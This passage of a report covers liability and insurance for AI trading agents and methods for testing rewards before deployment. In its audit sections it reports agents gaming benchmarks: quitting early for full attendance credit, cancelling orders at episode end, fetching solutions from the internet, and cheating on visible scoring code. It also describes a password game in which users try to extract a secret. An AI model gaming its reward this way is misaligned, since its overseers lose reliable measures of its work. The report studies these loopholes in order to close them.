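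Another option is to make a wealthier party pay for losses the operator can't cover. Shavell notes that extending liability to a parent company or an employer can reduce risk if that party has enough to lose and can control what the injurer does. An investor who owns most of an operator might be able to insist on testing, but someone who only holds its token could not.

### Insurance

Insurance can make a party with few assets pay for more of the harm it might cause. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. A policy that covers $500,000 costs $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can observe the person's care, lowering the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points cuts the premium by $500, while an uninsured person would save only $100 in expected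 payments.

People with few assets have little reason to buy such insurance. If the party with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward harm it could not otherwise pay for. Shavell shows that a party that cares only about its average wealth would buy no cover, so the law may have to require it.

Compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't observe care. A fully insured party loses nothing after an accident and pays the same premium whatever it does, so it takes no care. Even partial cover weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose someone with $200,000 could cause $1 million of harm and pays $30,000 for a policy that covers half of it. An accident would still bankrupt them, but they would lose only their remaining $170,000, rather than the $200,000 they would lose without insurance.

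Insurers can preserve some of the incentive to prevent losses by leaving part of each loss with the customer. In *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008) turn their contract into an insurance policy in which the firm keeps a cash reserve equal to the manager's expected future pay. In the example with b = 20, the firm pays the first 20 of each loss from this reserve and the insurer pays the other 80.

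With 0.05 losses a year, the insurer's average cost is 4 a year for each unit of size. The insurer charges less than this, and the premium falls as the reserve grows. If the principal's discount rate is 5% and the manager's is 10%, the premium is 3 when the reserve is 20 and 2 when the reserve reaches 40. A loss reduces the reserve and raises the premium again. If the reserve falls below 20 per unit of size, the policy requires the firm to shrink the project.

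*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other tools that insurers use, such as monitoring customers, requiring safety practices and refusing claims from customers who broke the rules. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout argues that this is most likely for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because a company that harms its own customers already risks losing their business. Trout recommends requiring developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophic risks with a specialized insurer, preferably one they own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has a commercial interest in the question.

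The case for compulsory insurance is weaker if depositors in a trading fund understand the risk, because they are the fund's customers. Shavell makes a similar point about firms, since informed customers will pay more for a safer product. But a depositor who sees only a 12% yield can't tell whether the operator tested its agent. An insurer could use a public ledger to see where the agent deposits money and adjust the premium daily, but would still have to inspect the testing and the reward formula separately.

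Insurance can also distort what the program learns. If the reward leaves out both the insured losses and the premium, the program will favour the riskiest pools that the policy covers. The reward should subtract a premium that varies with each pool's risk, because a flat premium, like a flat expected-loss charge, doesn't penalise riskier pools more than safer ones.

### Shared loss funds

Exchanges often make their users share losses that nobody else can pay. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) studies this practice in perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let traders bet far more money on a price than they put up. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 bet that a price will rise. If the price drops by 12% before the exchange can close the position, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

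The exchange first covers such shortfalls from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes winning traders' positions and uses some of their profit, which is called autodeleveraging. On October 10, 2025, the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra, who works at the DeFi risk-modeling firm Gauntlet, estimates that winning traders lost between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more than the exchange needed to cover the shortfall.

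This arrangement gives traders a reason to take more risk, because winners will cover part of their losses. The exchange has a similar reason to allow risky positions, since it can pass the worst losses to its most successful users. Chitra proves that this moral hazard grows with the size of the exchange. No rule for sharing the losses can always keep the exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly.

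A careful trading agent can suffer a rare loss because other traders were careless. If it uses a perpetual future to hedge against falling prices, the exchange may close that position during a crash, just when the agent needs it. A simulator that leaves out these forced closures will make the hedge look more reliable than it is.

Operators of trading agents could set up a shared fund of their own, but equal sharing would remove most of the incentive to prevent losses. If 100 operators split every loss equally, the operator in the earlier example would pay only $500,000 of a $50 million collapse. Testing would save it about $5,000 a year in contributions. After a collapse, it might also keep its customers and their fees, because the fund would have repaid the customers.

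The fund could restore the incentive by charging riskier members more or by making each operator pay the first part of its own losses. For this operator, that first part would have to be about $30 million if it kept its customers after a collapse. An operator with $1 million can't pay that, so the fund would have to turn it away or inspect its testing directly.

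## How can a reward be tested before real money depends on it?

Anyone who inspects an operator's testing should look for two tests, because an agent can pass one and fail the other. The first checks whether an agent can score well on the reward without serving the reward's purpose. The second checks how large the trained agent's rare losses could be. If the reward counts only interest, the worst loss of an agent that always puts everything in Pool B is easy to predict, but the reward is still wrong. An agent with a correct reward might still send its whole balance to the wrong address once in a million decisions.

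### Auditing a reward for loopholes

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) audited the scoring of *StoreBench*, a simulated online clothes shop that an AI agent runs for 30 to 365 days. Growth in the shop's assets counts for 70% of the score, shipping orders on time and handling returns for 20%, and attendance for 10%. The researchers examined 756 trials and searched the simulator's code for rules that an agent could exploit. The table shows four of the loopholes.

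| Loophole | How it worked | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting early | The attendance score counted only the periods an agent played, so leaving after 5 of 60 earned full marks | Count every period in the task |
| Cancelling at the end | Ending the episode cancelled open orders without a fine | Enforce every obligation due within the episode |
| Partial refunds | Refunding 80% of the price earned full credit | Give credit in proportion to the refund |
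| Decoy prices | Demand depended partly on the prices of sizes that were out of stock | Count only sizes in stock |

Some of these affected most of the trials. Agents got full marks for attendance in 97% of trials, including 16 in which they left early. In 478 trials, agents escaped at least five obligations when the episode ended.

For each loophole they closed, Raghuvanshi and colleagues wrote a permanent test that fails if the loophole reopens. They also built an "exploiter", a policy that tries every closed loophole, and they rerun it whenever they recalibrate the scores. The exploiter averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three honest trading policies averaged 0.46, 0.64 and 0.76, and a policy that attended but never did anything got 0.10.

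The audit also found rules that punished honest behaviour. Because of a rounding error, the payment system rejected some full refunds but accepted smaller ones. A trading reward that subtracts slippage twice has a similar fault, because it teaches the agent to avoid good trades.

A fix that works for one task can be incomplete for another. Enforcing obligations due within the episode works for a shop whose orders fall due in days, but in a 12-month lending simulation the same rule would still miss a write-off in month 18.

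### Loopholes that nobody has tried

The exploiter's low score shows that the fixes work against known loopholes. It isn't evidence about unknown ones, because the exploiter doesn't try them.

The audit's 756 trials provide some evidence, but less than their number suggests. If agents used a loophole in one trial out of 500, there would be a 22% chance that it never appeared in the audit. Training can then make a rare loophole common, because an agent that finds a profitable one by chance learns to use it again.

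Raghuvanshi and colleagues also tried low-compute automated searches on one task. The best of 300 random attempts scored 0.21, and the best of 300 that built on earlier successes scored 0.40, well below the pass mark of 0.72. They then trained a language model on the reward for 1,080 episodes, and it improved mainly by shipping orders and handling returns more reliably. These results are mildly reassuring, but the trained model passed only 3 of 99 test episodes, so a more capable model might find loopholes that this one missed.

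*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents in 147 simulated environments, shows how much an audit can miss. The developers audited the environments before training but still made 305 fixes to 114 of them during the run. Some repaired broken tasks or software failures, but many closed loopholes that the developers first noticed in the agents' behaviour rather than in the code.

Closing one loophole often led agents to another. In a set of software repair tasks, the developers removed the correct solutions from the project's stored history. A later audit found that agents had downloaded the project or its solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored an average of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. The report recommends fixing the underlying property instead of blocking one route. If Pool B were banned by name, a lending agent would move the money to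 the next pool like it. An accurate charge for expected losses would make all such pools unattractive.

Patches that address only the symptom can keep failing. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in five simulated systems of rules, including ones for drug patents and credit cards, and patched loopholes as the models found them. New loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds, partly because many patches ruled out a particular wording but left the mechanism intact.

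A designer can also use AI agents to look for loopholes before training. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had one agent attack a scoring program and another repair it, then repeated the attack on the repaired version. They tested the results on 102 computer tasks with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs. When Opus 5 could read the scoring code, it cheated successfully in 99% of trials on the original tasks, 73% after one round of repairs and 63% after repeated rounds. A repaired program must also still accept honest solutions. Without checks for this, the honest success rate fell to 71%, compared with 91% with them.

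A reward may still have exploits after a search stops finding them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on a language model, ran an attacking agent until it could find no exploit in any of the coding environments, but still audited the agents' behaviour throughout training.

One quick check is to score policies that make no real decisions. In one *Avalon-M1* task, a program that answered "error" to every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. A lending reward should be tested the same way, on a policy that always picks the highest yield. With p at 10%, that policy should score well below one that always chooses Pool A.

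### Forecasting the worst loss

If a designer tests an agent in a few hundred simulated markets and then lets it make millions of decisions, the worst failure will probably not appear in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) study how to forecast that failure from a small sample, using a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025.

The method gives each task a risk score that measures how close the agent came to failing, even if it didn't fail. The designer scores a small "fit set" of tasks, takes the highest scores and fits a straight line:

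log(share of tasks that score above τ) ≈ aτ + b

Here τ is a score, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. Suppose one task in 10 scores above 20, and one in 100 scores above 30. Each tenfold drop in frequency adds 10 points, so the line predicts that one task in 10,000 will score above 50. This method, like others from extreme value theory, assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the near tail.

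The largest share of the fund that a lending agent ever puts in one pool would be a more informative risk score than the money it loses to exploits. Exploit losses would be a poor score because they are zero in every year without an exploit, whereas the largest share varies even when no pool fails.

The forecast can be much too low if deployment includes a rare kind of task that the fit set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on toxic messages from real users and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models.

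A better formula can't solve this if common tasks carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to make the forecast accurate:

1. Split a large collection of training tasks at random into a small fit set and a larger set that stands in for deployment.
2. Use the fit set to forecast the highest scores in the larger set.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.
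4. Repeat with new splits and new tasks.

A model could also correct a forecast that is too low by becoming more dangerous on ordinary tasks. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a task's risk score.

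Two experiments tested the method. In a password game, a small language model had to keep a secret while users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. In a grid of cells, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps, which appeared in only 0.15% of layouts. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast on new tasks. Calibration means correcting the forecast according to its past errors.

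| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk or raise return | Below 6 | 15 |
| The same, with calibration | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training for accurate forecasts | About 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | About 75 | 52 |

In the grid, forecast training had no advantage over ordinary training until calibration was added. It did improve the agent in other ways, reducing its largest shortfall below the best possible return to less than a third of the original. On the toxic messages, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error to about a third and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of messages.

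The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, most of the tasks were artificial, and the new tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks. A lending agent trained this way on market crashes might have a worst case that is predictable in a crash but not in an exploit. Related work, including the study by Yang and colleagues, estimates the probability of rare failures in language models by sampling those failures more often than they would normally occur.

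### Inserting exploits into the two-pool example

For the two pools, a designer can test the reward and the training together by inserting exploits and seeing when the agent leaves Pool B:

1. Choose several values of p on both sides of the break-even point, such as 0%, 3%, 10% and 20%.
2. In each simulated year, make Pool B fail with that probability and take both the deposit and the interest.
3. Train a separate agent at each value, or train one agent that receives an estimate of p along with prices and yields.
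4. Record how much money each agent puts in B.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If a designer trains one agent and gives it no information about p, the agent will make the same choice at every value of p. The test would then measure how much the agent loses, but not whether it responds to the risk.

An agent that maximizes expected return should leave B when p passes the break-even point of 6.25%. If it leaves at a different value, that value is a clue to the fault. B pays $7 more than A in a clean year, so the agent should switch at

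p = $7 / (amount by which an exploit lowers the reward)

A correct reward falls from a gain of $12 to a loss of $100, a difference of $112.

| Reward | Amount by which an exploit lowers it | Agent leaves B above |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $112 | 6.25% |
| Subtracts an expected-loss charge and the actual loss | $224, including the charge | 3.1% |
| Clips losses at $30 | $42 | 16.7% |
| Removes the interest but not the deposit | $12 | 58.3% |
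| Counts the advertised interest whatever happens | $0 | Never |

A risk-averse agent should leave earlier or, as with logarithmic utility, more gradually, so the designer needs to calculate the correct behavior for the chosen objective before running the test.

Values of p very close to 6.25% make poor tests. At 10%, about 256 simulated years are enough to tell the pools apart. At 6%, their expected returns differ by only 28 cents, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about 36,000 simulated years. Importance sampling can reduce that number. An agent that still chooses B at 6.5% may only need more training, but one that chooses B at 20% has a more serious problem.

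The designer can repeat the test with the write-off in month 6, then 12, then 18. If the agent leaves B at about the right p when the loss comes early but never leaves when it comes late, the likely cause is discounting or an episode that ends too soon.

An agent built on a language model might pass a test based on real exploits by remembering them. In a cricket-betting environment in *Avalon-M1*, agents won 61.8% of their bets, while the market's odds implied they would win 57.5%. *Avalon-M1* describes this as consistent with the model having learned the results from its training data. In a simulator of catastrophe insurance, the developers altered historical storms so that agents couldn't recognize the year. Exploits inserted into a test should similarly affect pools with invented names and occur on random dates.

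### Losses that nobody thought to insert

The main objection to such tests is that they cover only the losses someone thought to include. According to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023), the Federal Reserve's yearly bank stress tests assumed a recession with falling interest rates in every year except 2013 and 2015. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after rising rates had reduced the value of its investments.

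A lending simulator that inserted flaws only in a pool's own code would have a similar gap, because it would miss losses that start elsewhere. *How the rsETH Bridge Exploit Tested Aave's Solvency* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Aave's April 2026 losses began with a bridge outside the platform.

A test can simulate a loss without specifying its cause. A depositor who loses everything is in the same position whether the cause was a coding flaw, a dishonest insider or a failed bridge. A simulator that sometimes reduces a deposit to zero therefore covers all of these, including causes that nobody has imagined. The cause still affects how often losses happen and which pools fail together, so a designer would also need to test simultaneous failures.

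Banks use a more systematic version called a reverse stress test. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) defines it as starting from a bad outcome, such as insolvency, and looking for scenarios that could lead there. It also advises that invented scenarios may be necessary when the historical data contain no severe crisis. The $100 fund has to close if it falls below $80, and a total loss in Pool B would cause that if the agent had put more than about $24 there. With ten pools, the designer would look for every group of pools whose joint failure would close the fund, and then check what the pools in each group have in common.

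Statistics can also help estimate how much a list of known losses leaves out. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on the Good–Turing method, which estimates the total probability of events missing from a sample. The simplest version divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a list of 1,000 thefts included 30 with a cause that appeared only once, about 3% of future thefts would have a cause not yet on the list.

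This estimate assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. Thieves change their methods when old ones stop working, and an agent in training repeats whatever earns reward, so the true share of new causes could be much higher. The estimate also covers only how often new causes will appear, and one large theft could matter more than all the others.

The strongest reply is to limit the damage from any loss, expected or not. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market with 400 agents that traded as language models had in earlier tests. One fake headline crashed the market in every run, and the trading pause that American exchanges use never started. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model prevented the crash without having to detect that the headline was fake.

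A rule that sells after a price fall would not help in an exploit, because there would be nothing left to sell. A cap on the deposit limits the loss whatever the cause, as long as the agent can't change the cap. The designer can test the cap by having the agent's software order a $50 deposit in Pool B when the limit is $10, and checking that the order fails.
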